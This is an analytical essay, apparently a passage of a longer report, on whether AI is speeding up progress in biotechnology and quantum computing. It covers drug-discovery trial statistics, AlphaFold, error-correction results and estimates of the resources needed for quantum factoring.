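NHGRI estimates that sequencing a human-sized genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022. The cost fell by an average factor of 1.8 a year, much faster than Moore's law, but very unevenly.

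| Period | Cost per genome | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.5 |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5.5 |
| October 2011 to January 2015 | $7,700 to $4,000 | 1.2 |
| January to October 2015 | $4,000 to $1,250 | 4.7 |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 to $525 | 1.1 |

The two fast periods lasted less than five years in total but account for about two-thirds of the fall in sequencing cost on a logarithmic scale. The first came from new machines that could read millions of DNA fragments at once. The second came when sequencing centres adopted a larger version of these machines, built to sequence human genomes in bulk. AI had little to do with either. Since 2015, the cost has fallen more slowly than it would have under Moore's law.

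The price of writing DNA has fallen more slowly than the price of reading it. A synthetic gene cost roughly $10 per base (one letter of the sequence) around 2000 and a little under 10 cents by 2017, according to price surveys by the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson. The price therefore fell by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and list prices have changed little since.

Drug development, by contrast, became less productive. In 2012, Jack Scannell and several coauthors described the decline and called it Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), according to Think Insights. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold.

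This decline counts against the wider claim, because the tools of drug research improved enormously over the same period. Scannell's team noted that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that each chemist could make hundreds of times as many compounds a year. They offered several explanations for the decline. A new drug has to beat all the older ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies also came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against isolated proteins, which is fast but often a poor guide to what happens in a patient. Companies that use AI to screen molecules even faster could make the same mistake.

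The decline in new drugs per billion dollars of research spending has slowed since 2010 and may have ended. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 20 novel drugs in 2005 and 46 in 2025, according to the research contractor Charles River. *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a blogger's analysis of public data, estimates about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars between 2012 and 2015, with a small rise since then.

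Costs at the largest companies have kept rising, though. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch cost $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. If each figure is in that year's dollars, the cost rose about 50 percent after inflation, a rate that doubles it roughly every 25 years. Returns on research have recovered recently, but mostly because of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. Without them, Deloitte's figure for the 2025 return drops from 7.0 to 2.9 percent.

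Most drugs that reach the market today entered trials about a decade ago, before AI could have helped much with their discovery. So AI can't explain the improvement since 2010, and the continuing rise in costs isn't evidence that AI is ineffective.

### Predicting and designing proteins

AI's best-known success in biology is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Shape matters because most drugs work by fitting into a particular part of a protein. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, on protein shapes scientists had worked out by experiment. The model also compares related proteins from many species, because parts that change together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein.

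Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold usually takes minutes. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had solved. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind small molecules. According to its developers' paper, summarised in Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*, it does so far more accurately than the tools chemists used before.

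AlphaFold's effect on the pace of biology as a whole is much harder to measure. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new protein structures to public databases, though some of them were probably more productive to begin with. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole increase, it is tiny beside the thousandfold increase in available protein shapes, because people still have to choose a protein worth studying, find out what it does, and work out whether blocking it would help a patient, which AlphaFold can't predict.

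Investors have funded AI drug design faster than it has produced medicines. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet set up to design drugs with AlphaFold's successors, raised $5 billion in November 2026, the largest such round in the industry's history. It had not yet tested a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. Its chief executive had first promised clinical trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026.

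Other systems design new proteins instead of predicting the shapes of existing ones. Antibodies, proteins that stick to a particular target, are especially useful as drugs. Companies usually find them by immunising animals or screening enormous collections of antibodies. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tested a model called Chai-2 on 52 targets, none of which had a known antibody structure in the main public database. The model designed up to 20 antibodies for each target, which were then made and tested in a laboratory. About 16 percent stuck to their target, compared with less than 0.1 percent for earlier computational methods, and the process took under two weeks.

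Chai-2 produced at least one working antibody for half of the targets. If every design had had the same 16 percent chance of working, 20 tries would have succeeded for about 97 percent of the targets, so Chai-2 must have done very well on some and failed on others. The experiment mainly measured whether the antibodies stuck to their targets. A drug must also be safe, last long enough in the body and change the course of a disease.

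Companies that use AI seem to find drug candidates faster. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and design drugs, says it took an average of 12 to 18 months to nominate each of 22 candidates between 2021 and 2024, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. The comparison is Insilico's own and doesn't include the years spent building the software. In an analysis presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026, companies with AI-enabled drugs had taken a median of 6.5 years from their founding to their first human trial, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

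### In the laboratory

Robots have worked in biology laboratories for decades. In 2009 researchers at Aberystwyth and Cambridge reported that a robot called Adam had formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them by itself. Language models can now plan a much wider range of experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system in which GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. After more than 36,000 reactions, the system had cut the cost of making one test protein by 40 percent.

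That problem is unusually easy to automate because the reactions take hours, the protein glows so a machine can measure the result, and nobody has to wait for cells to grow. Still, automated laboratories could matter a lot if Weitzman is right that the capacity to test ideas limits progress. Doubling the number of robots roughly doubles that capacity, but also roughly doubles the cost unless AI chooses better experiments.

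Most laboratory work still depends on people working by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. After eight weeks, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group had completed the main series of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

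So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants were novices, and models have improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps experienced biologists. But it does suggest that high scores on written biology tests are a poor guide to results in the lab.

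Models have also struggled to analyse biological data. OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro contains 129 problems in genomics and related fields, each of which requires a chain of decisions where one mistake can make the answer wrong. Turner (2026), in *Five things (July 2, 2026)*, explains that models often noticed a warning sign in the data but didn't adjust their analysis. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved 31.5 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5.5. If scores keep improving at that pace, data analysis may not remain a bottleneck for long.

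Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints (papers released before peer review) acknowledged using language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The share in mathematics had already reached 25 percent in August.

The true share is probably higher. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that Peking University researchers found an acknowledgement of AI use in only one in 40 of the papers they suspected of containing AI-written text. But an acknowledgement may mean only that a model corrected the grammar, so adoption is weak evidence of faster research.

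### How AI-discovered drugs fare in patients

Companies test a new drug in three phases. In Phase 1, they check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. In Phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and in Phase 3, they compare it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients.

The best-known results for AI come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group. They found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, as *Redefining drug discovery* recounts. Only ten drugs had completed Phase 2, and about 40 percent of those passed, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

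Newer analyses cover more drugs. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares AI programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. A census in *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, which Heffernan summarises, covers 129 drugs that had entered trials by March 2026. The industry averages below come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group.

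| Drugs | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 | Would pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| AI-discovered, to 2023 | 88% | 40% | 35% |
| AI programmes at small companies | 75% | same as similar companies | about 22% |
| AI-enabled, to March 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |

The last column multiplies the first two and assumes that small companies pass Phase 2 at the average rate. In the census, AI drugs did much better in Phase 1 and much worse in Phase 2, so the same share got through both. AI may have moved failures to a later and more expensive stage. But more than half of the drugs in the census were for cancer, where drugs have historically failed more often than average, so the comparison probably understates how well AI drugs do. IQVIA's comparison is fairer because it matches companies by size and verifies that they used AI, although its group of drugs is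 also small.

A higher baseline would shrink the advantage in Phase 1. Estimates of the historical pass rate range from 40 to 65 percent, but the FDA's guide, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, gives about 70 percent. The 75 percent pass rate for AI drugs is only about 5 points higher than that.

Some reports give a higher success rate in Phase 2. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* compares a 45 percent advancement rate at AI companies with 29 percent for the industry. An analysis of 46 programmes by the consultancy Oliver Wyman gives the same 45 percent, but roughly half of those programmes were still running and could fail.

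*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why AI might help drugs in Phase 1 trials but not in Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs and breaks it down, and AI is good at designing molecules with the right properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, said in 2026 that scientists have good models of atoms and proteins but none of people, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*.

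The Phase 1 results may reflect the choice of projects rather than the AI itself. Bender and colleagues, whose argument appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI programmes work on familiar diseases and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The definition of an AI drug is also loose. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that the label covers everything from drugs where AI helped with one step to drugs where it guided the whole search, and that companies themselves report many of the results.

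### The drugs that have got furthest

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the most important test so far, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial in July that will follow 320 patients for a year each. City News Service expects it to run until the end of 2029.

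Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to the market. Takeda reports that about 70 percent of patients in its Phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and the FDA is due to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027. In another Phase 3 trial, more than 2.5 times as many patients had completely clear skin with zasocitinib as with deucravacitinib, an approved drug, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026).

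But both pills block the same protein, so scientists already knew blocking it worked. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, designed it with physics simulations as well as machine learning, and people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. The AI-engineered asthma antibody GB-0895, which entered Phase 3 in December 2025, also has a proven target. These drugs may be better than their predecessors, but they are weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

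Whether the FDA has approved an AI-discovered drug also depends on the definition. In September 2026 it approved lirafugratinib for a rare bile duct cancer, after tumours shrank in 46 percent of the 116 patients in a trial without a comparison group. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug with a platform that combines experiments, simulations of moving proteins and machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI nevertheless counted no fully approved AI-discovered drugs as of October.

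Many AI drugs have failed. DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than a year to design, but its developers dropped it in 2022. Recursion Pharmaceuticals ended two programmes in 2025 after disappointing Phase 2 data, and Schrödinger stopped testing a leukaemia drug that may have contributed to two deaths. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes another failure, a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that didn't get beyond an early trial. Most drugs fail, so these examples alone prove little. But Insilico's chief scientist, Ren Feng, acknowledges that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, and says too few have finished late-stage trials.

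### How much time faster discovery saves

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the usual time from choosing a target to refining a molecule at four to five years, and Insilico's time for rentosertib at about 18 months. Human trials, including the gaps between them, took an average of 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Discovery therefore takes about 4.5 of 14.5 years, or 31 percent, and AI makes it three times faster. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole process:

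1 / ((1 − 0.31) + 0.31 / 3) = 1.26

Faster discovery shortens the path to a new drug from 14.5 years to 11.5, making it 26 percent faster. If AI could design the drug instantly, the path would still take ten years, making it only 45 percent faster. Including animal testing and the FDA's review, which the calculation leaves out, would make the speed-up even smaller.

Rentosertib fits this estimate well. It entered human trials in 2021, after about 18 months of discovery. If its Phase 3 trial succeeds and regulators approve it in 2030, it will have taken ten or eleven years.

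Meanwhile, trials took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, which cancelled more than a third of the three years that AI can save. Finding enough patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9, and IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications* reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

Halving the length of clinical trials would save more time than making drug discovery instant. AI may help shorten trials and especially the gaps between them, when companies are making decisions and doing paperwork rather than waiting for patients to respond. The evidence so far is modest. In one randomised test, research staff used a language model to check whether cancer patients were eligible for trials. This raised their accuracy from 71.1 to 76.5 percent but barely reduced the time per patient, from 37.8 to 37.4 minutes.

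### When better candidates matter more than saved time

AI may help more by picking better drug candidates than by speeding up development. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so a company with better candidates could produce more medicines from the same number of trials.

This example assumes that 100 candidates enter trials each year and pass Phases 1 and 2 at the industry's average rates. If 53 percent of the remaining candidates then pass Phase 3 and win approval, which is also close to average, the industry gets eight new drugs a year. The table shows how many more it would get in the 20 years after the first improved drugs arrive.

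| Change | Approvals a year | Extra drugs after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery takes three years less | 8 | 24 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 75% | 11.5 | 71 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 58% | 16 | 160 |
| Success rates from the 2026 census | 8 | about 1 |

Saving three years on every drug brings approvals forward, which adds three years' worth of approvals once. This greatly benefits patients who would otherwise have died waiting, but the number of drugs approved each year stays the same. A higher success rate adds drugs every year. These extra drugs outnumber the one-time gain after three years if AI doubles Phase 2 success, and after about seven if AI raises only Phase 1 success to 75 percent. If AI merely moves failures from Phase 1 to Phase 2, the overall success rate doesn't rise, so no drugs are added and companies lose more money on each failure.

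The proponents' argument therefore depends mostly on Phase 2, where AI has yet to show a clear advantage. There is good reason to think results can improve, since a 2024 study in *Nature* found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the choice of target. Cheap sequencing produced much of that genetic evidence, and AI could help researchers interpret it.

Even if every candidate succeeded, approvals would rise only 12.5-fold, from 8 to 100 a year. Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biological discoveries. For new drugs to increase as much, 80 of the 100 candidates would have to succeed. More realistically, the increase would require a combination of better candidates, cheaper trials and many more trials.

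AI could supply the extra drug candidates, but companies would still have to pay for testing them. So far there is no sign of a large increase. The number of drugs in development worldwide fell from 23,875 to 22,940 in the year to January 2026, the first drop since the 1990s. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* notes that a change in counting explains part of the drop.

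### Signs that output has changed

The most direct sign that AI is speeding up biotechnology would be a sustained rise in drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research. A single good year means little because, if the FDA approves an average of 46 drugs a year, chance alone will often move the count by seven in either direction. Trials take so long that drugs discovered with today's AI won't reach the market in large numbers until the 2030s.

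Phase 2 results will arrive sooner. If AI doubled the success rate from 29 to 58 percent, about 20 completed programmes would usually be enough to detect the change. Detecting an increase to 40 percent would take about 140. According to IntuitionLabs, the 2026 oncology-society count included 117 AI-enabled drugs in trials, only eight of which had completed Phase 2. To make the test fair, independent researchers should decide which drugs count as AI-discovered before the results are known, and report drugs with new targets separately.

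The time from choosing a target to approval would show whether AI is also speeding up trials. If many drugs took well under ten years, faster discovery couldn't be the only reason. Progress would be accelerating if the gains kept getting larger, for example if 8 percent of the candidates entering trials in 2020 eventually won approval, then 12 percent of those from 2025 (a 1.5-fold rise) and 24 percent of those from 2030 (a twofold rise). If the rate stopped rising at 12 percent, that would be another jump, like the ones in the cost of sequencing.

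## How fast quantum computing improves and how much it owes to AI

Quantum computing has no long, consistent record like biotechnology's records of sequencing costs and drug approvals. The machines are new, companies build them in very different ways, and there is no single measure of how well they perform. People have still proposed growth laws for them.

### Neven's law and the cost of imitation

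In May 2019 Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, told a symposium that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a "doubly exponential" rate. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported the idea as "Neven's law". In doubly exponential growth, a quantity squares at regular intervals instead of doubling.

Scientific American's *A New “Law” Suggests Quantum Supremacy Could Happen This Year* traces this pace to two exponentials, one inside the other. The first is growth in the number of qubits. The second is the cost of simulating them, because an ordinary computer that simulates n qubits exactly generally has to keep track of 2^n numbers. If a machine starts with n₀ qubits and the number doubles every T years, then after t years

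cost of simulation = 2^(n₀ × 2^(t/T))

Fifty qubits require about 10^15 numbers and 100 qubits about 10^30.

In *Quanta of Solace*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson states the law more carefully, saying that the difficulty of simulating the best quantum computer on a fixed classical one grows doubly exponentially. That difficulty is a poor measure of how much useful work the quantum computer can do. No computer could simulate every molecule in a cup of tea, for example, even though the tea does no calculation.

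Factoring shows how different the two measures are. Craig Gidney of Google estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes 1,399 logical qubits, and a 4,096-bit number takes 2,692. Factoring a number twice as long therefore takes nearly twice as many logical qubits and about six times as many of the most resource-intensive operations, but the computation needed to simulate the machine by brute force roughly squares.

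The first exponential is doubtful too. Google's leading chip had 53 working qubits in 2019 and 105 in 2024, about one doubling in five years. The physicist Jonathan Dowling made a different complaint in *On The Dowling-"Neven" Law* (Quantum Pundit, 2019), which calls the law a trivial observation that specialists had known for decades.

Jensen Huang's forecast is more modest. In January 2025 he said useful quantum computers were 20 years away, then took it back in March, as Mukherjee (2025) reports. In June he said he could expect ten times more logical qubits every five years, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Sees Quantum Computing Reaching ‘Inflection Point’*. The number would grow by a factor of 1.58 a year, doubling every 18 months. Huang compared this to Moore's law, which is often misquoted as a doubling every 18 months. It is slower than the growth he hopes for in AI computing.

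Sceptics doubt that even this pace will last. *Next Steps in Quantum Computing* (2019), a workshop report by computer scientists, points out that quantum computing lacked the cycle of sales and investment that sustained Moore's law. Seven years later, that cycle has barely started. The quantum computer maker Infleqtion had revenue of $12.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, about as much as Nvidia takes in every half hour. The analyst Olivier Ezratty argued in *Is There a Moore's Law for Quantum Computing?* (2023) that qubit quality has several measures and no single manufacturing advance improves them all. He thought accuracy, which matters most, was improving rather slowly, especially in larger machines.

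### How error correction works

Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes billions of operations, so even a low error rate matters. On Helios, a 98-qubit machine built by Quantinuum, an operation on two qubits goes wrong about 8 times in 10,000, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026).

Long calculations therefore need logical qubits. Reading the physical qubits that hold the information, called data qubits, would destroy the calculation, so the machine runs repeated rounds of checks, measuring extra qubits that reveal only whether groups of data qubits still agree. A decoder, which is a program on an ordinary computer, then works out which errors most likely happened. The logical qubit fails when the decoder gets this wrong.

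The distance of a code, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without setting off any check. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, distance 5 any two and distance 7 any three. But larger codes also have more parts that can fail. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual rule for which effect wins:

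logical error rate ∝ (p / p_th)^((d + 1) / 2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold below which larger codes reduce logical errors, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each step up in code distance, such as from 3 to 5, multiplies the logical error rate by p / p_th. If p is half the threshold, each step halves the logical error rate.

Google's Willow chip achieved this halving in 2024, giving the field the evidence it had been waiting for that a bigger code could more than offset the extra errors it brings. But the best Willow result that Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* cites is still 772 errors per million rounds. Reaching one error per trillion rounds would take 30 more halvings, which would mean enlarging the grid of data qubits from 7×7 to 67×67. One logical qubit would then need almost 4,500 data qubits, plus about as many again to check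 for errors.

As physical qubits improve, logical error rates fall much faster than physical ones. If engineers halved Willow's physical error rate, each step up in code distance would cut the logical error rate by a factor of four instead of two, and at distance 7 the logical error rate would fall 16-fold. Logical error rates can therefore fall sharply while the hardware improves at a steady pace, which could easily look like acceleration on a chart.

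### What has followed Willow

The largest improvement since then came in October 2026, when Lavasani and colleagues tested three sizes of code on Helios. Each run stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds of checks.

| Distance | Data qubits | All qubits used | Failed runs | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 5 |

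Errors fell about 12-fold with each step. Because only three runs failed at distance 7, the true rate there could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 per million.

Much of the gain came from dealing with leakage, in which an atom leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1 and then causes errors in operations on neighbouring atoms. Quantinuum's physicists used laser pulses to return these atoms to those states, which cut the logical error rate fourfold at code distance 3 and eightfold at code distance 5.

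Helios had about 150 times fewer errors per round than Willow, but the two machines use different technologies, so the gap doesn't measure two years' progress in one technology. Willow uses superconducting circuits, and Helios uses charged barium atoms that it moves so that any two can interact. Atoms are more accurate but much slower. Designers typically assume that a round of checks takes about a millisecond with trapped atoms and a microsecond with superconducting circuits.

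At a 12-fold improvement per step, a logical qubit with one error in a trillion would need a code distance of about 19 to 21, or roughly 270 to 330 data qubits. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that Quantinuum projects 100 such logical qubits from about 30,000 physical ones. The two estimates agree if the projection leaves out the qubits used to check for errors.

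Storing information is also easier than calculating with it. In a test of operations on two logical qubits, about 70 in a million failed. The test used distance 5 because two logical qubits of distance 7 wouldn't fit on the machine, and at distance 5 the error rate for storage alone was 38 per million. This partly explains why the test's error rate was over ten times the record, as press reports noted.

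Other teams have made many more logical qubits with much weaker protection.

| Date | Team | Logical qubits | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | QuEra and Harvard | 48 | Ran calculations with fewer errors than physical qubits |
| November 2024 | Atom Computing and Microsoft | 24 | Entangled them (linked them in one quantum state) |
| December 2024 | Google | 1 | Halved errors with each step in distance |
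| July 2026 | IBM and the University of Chicago | 70 | Ran a circuit too hard for leading simulation methods |
| September 2026 | Infleqtion | 30 | Entangled them, using 80 physical qubits |
| October 2026 | Quantinuum | 1 | Cut errors 12-fold with each step in distance |

Between the two largest entries, the number grew by a factor of only about 1.16 a year, well below Huang's forecast. But the rows measure different things, so any growth rate calculated from them would mean little.

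Quantum Pirates notes that IBM's 70 logical qubits, for example, took only 97 physical ones because the code detected errors instead of correcting them. The researchers threw away the runs in which a check failed. IBM (2026) says this made the effective error rate ten times lower than the physical qubits' rate, over a circuit with 2,415 two-qubit operations. But throwing runs away works only for short calculations. If each step has a 1 percent chance of setting off a check, 37 percent of runs survive 100 steps and only about 0.004 percent survive 1,000. IBM also chose the task because it is hard for ordinary computers to imitate, and Neven's law is about that same difficulty.

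Some codes fall between these extremes. In September 2026 Quantinuum stored two logical qubits in a code of 20 data qubits. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that the error rate fell 4.5-fold when the code grew from 10 data qubits to 20. The October code protected its qubit better but needed almost four times as many data qubits per logical qubit.

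The number of physical qubits is an even poorer measure of progress. IBM and Atom Computing had both passed 1,000 by the end of 2023, according to the Russian site Ferra.ru, yet two of the most impressive results of 2026 came from machines using fewer than 100. Helios holds one good logical qubit at its best setting, and a physicist who was not involved in the Helios work told New Scientist that known useful applications need on the order of 100.

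### Smaller machines for the same problem

A quantum computer can also get closer to being useful without any change in the hardware, if researchers find a way to solve the same problem with fewer resources. The standard benchmark is RSA-2048, an encryption scheme that an attacker can break by factoring a 2,048-bit number into its two primes. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors numbers efficiently, and researchers have been estimating how large a machine it needs ever since.

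Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites a 2012 estimate that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take one billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced this to 20 million, and Gidney reduced it to under one million in 2025. The estimate thus fell a thousandfold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year, at nearly the same pace before and after 2019. This progress was steady and exponential, and people achieved most of it by hand.

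Estimates have since fallen further, mostly because researchers assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes that fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) relies on qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Physics World reports an estimate from the company Oratomic that assumes arrays of neutral atoms.

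A machine with fewer qubits may need much longer to do the same computation, so multiplying the number of qubits by the running time gives a fairer comparison than counting qubits alone.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | 1 million | 5 days | 120 million |
| Pinnacle, small version, 2026 | 100,000 | 1 month | 72 million |
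| Pinnacle, fast version, 2026 | 1 million | 8 hours | 8 million |
| Oratomic, 2026 | 10,000 | 100 years | 9 billion |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1.7 million |

Gidney's 2025 design used only a quarter fewer qubit-hours than the 2019 design. It reduced the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,399, but needed more than twice as many Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that use most of the computing resources. The trade was still useful because building a large machine is harder than running a smaller one for five days.

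The running time in the Oratomic row comes from QuTech (2026), a Dutch research institute. With ten thousand qubits, breaking one key would take a century, so reaching that qubit count would not make the attack practical.

The newest designs may also be harder to build than their size suggests. In Pinnacle, each qubit needs links to ten others, including distant ones, whereas Willow's layout needs links to only four neighbours. For this reason, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Google study, compares only estimates with similar hardware assumptions. This seems sensible, because otherwise a change in assumptions would look like progress. For the related task of breaking elliptic-curve encryption, the study judges a machine with half a million qubits and simple links more feasible than a Pinnacle machine with fewer than 100,000.

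### AI decoders

AI's most famous contribution to quantum computing is AlphaQubit, a neural network that Google DeepMind built to decode errors. In a 2024 *Nature* article, its developers reported that on data from an earlier Google chip, it made 6 percent fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder, which was too slow for practical use, and 30 percent fewer than a good fast one. At Willow's rate of improvement per step in code distance, the 30 percent reduction equals about half a step. AlphaQubit was also too slow to keep up with a superconducting machine.

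The Helios experiment offers a better test because Lavasani and colleagues ran four decoders on the same data.

| Decoder | Uses AI | Failures at distance 5 | Failures at distance 7 | Improvement per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | No | 17 | 3 | 12 times |
| Frontier | No | 18 | 3 | 11 times |
| Transformer network | Yes | 29 | 5 | 8 times |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 37 | 3 | 7 times |

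Quantinuum's press release (2026) lists "tailored AI decoders" among the parts of the system behind the record. But the record figures come from Tesseract, which uses a conventional search. The two neural networks did somewhat worse, but they are faster, taking a few hundred microseconds for each round, about a tenth of the time the machine needs to produce the data. Tesseract generally can't keep up with the machine, and a decoder that falls behind would eventually stall the calculation. Frontier, which is also conventional software, can keep up and was about as accurate as Tesseract. On this machine, then, AI provided a workable decoder but did not solve a problem that conventional software couldn't.

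AI may help more with decoding codes like Pinnacle's, which is difficult. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the decoding time at 30 to 100 milliseconds, long enough to slow the whole computer. If a neural network could decode them accurately in one millisecond, a class of much smaller machines would become more practical. Lavasani and colleagues also suggest a hybrid in which a network handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a conventional decoder.

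### Keeping the machine tuned

Quantum computers need constant adjustment. In August 2026, QuEra (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had written the control program for a laser system in one of its machines. When the laser drifted off its frequency, the program restored it in 695 of 700 trials, usually in less than six seconds, according to OODA Loop's *Claude-developed controller fixes quantum computer laser drift in seconds*. An expert needs minutes to do this. QuEra's engineers set the limits of the experiment, supervised it and decided what counted as success, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*.

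The published comparison uses a specialist working by hand, not the best automatic controller an engineer could have written, so the gain over non-AI methods is unclear. The effect on the whole machine depends on how often the laser fails. If failures stopped the machine for five minutes in every hour, fixing them instantly would add 9 percent to the time available for calculations.

Automatic tuning could matter more as machines grow. A computer with a hundred times as many lasers can't have a hundred times as many experts to tune them, so building one would require automatic tuning. QuEra plans to extend the method to other parts of its machines, but so far it has shown only that AI can automate this one task.

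### Circuits that AI has designed

AI has made its clearest gains in circuit design, finding a sequence of operations that performs a given calculation with fewer resources. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*. Ordinary computers can't check most large quantum circuits, but many of the most resource-intensive parts do ordinary arithmetic in a reversible form. Given a definite input, such as the number 37, these parts produce one definite output, so an ordinary computer can simulate them one gate at a time and check the answer.

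Passing tests on a random sample of inputs is strong evidence that a circuit rarely fails. If a circuit fails on more than 1 percent of inputs, the chance that it passes 10,240 random tests in a row is below 0.99^10,240, or about 1 in 10^45. An AI system can therefore propose a change, learn within seconds whether the circuit still works and how many resources it needs, and try again. AlphaEvolve depends on the same kind of automatic scoring.

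Khattar and colleagues describe an open competition to improve a circuit used in breaking elliptic-curve encryption. More than 100 people took part, most with no background in quantum computing. They used AI coding agents to cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half.

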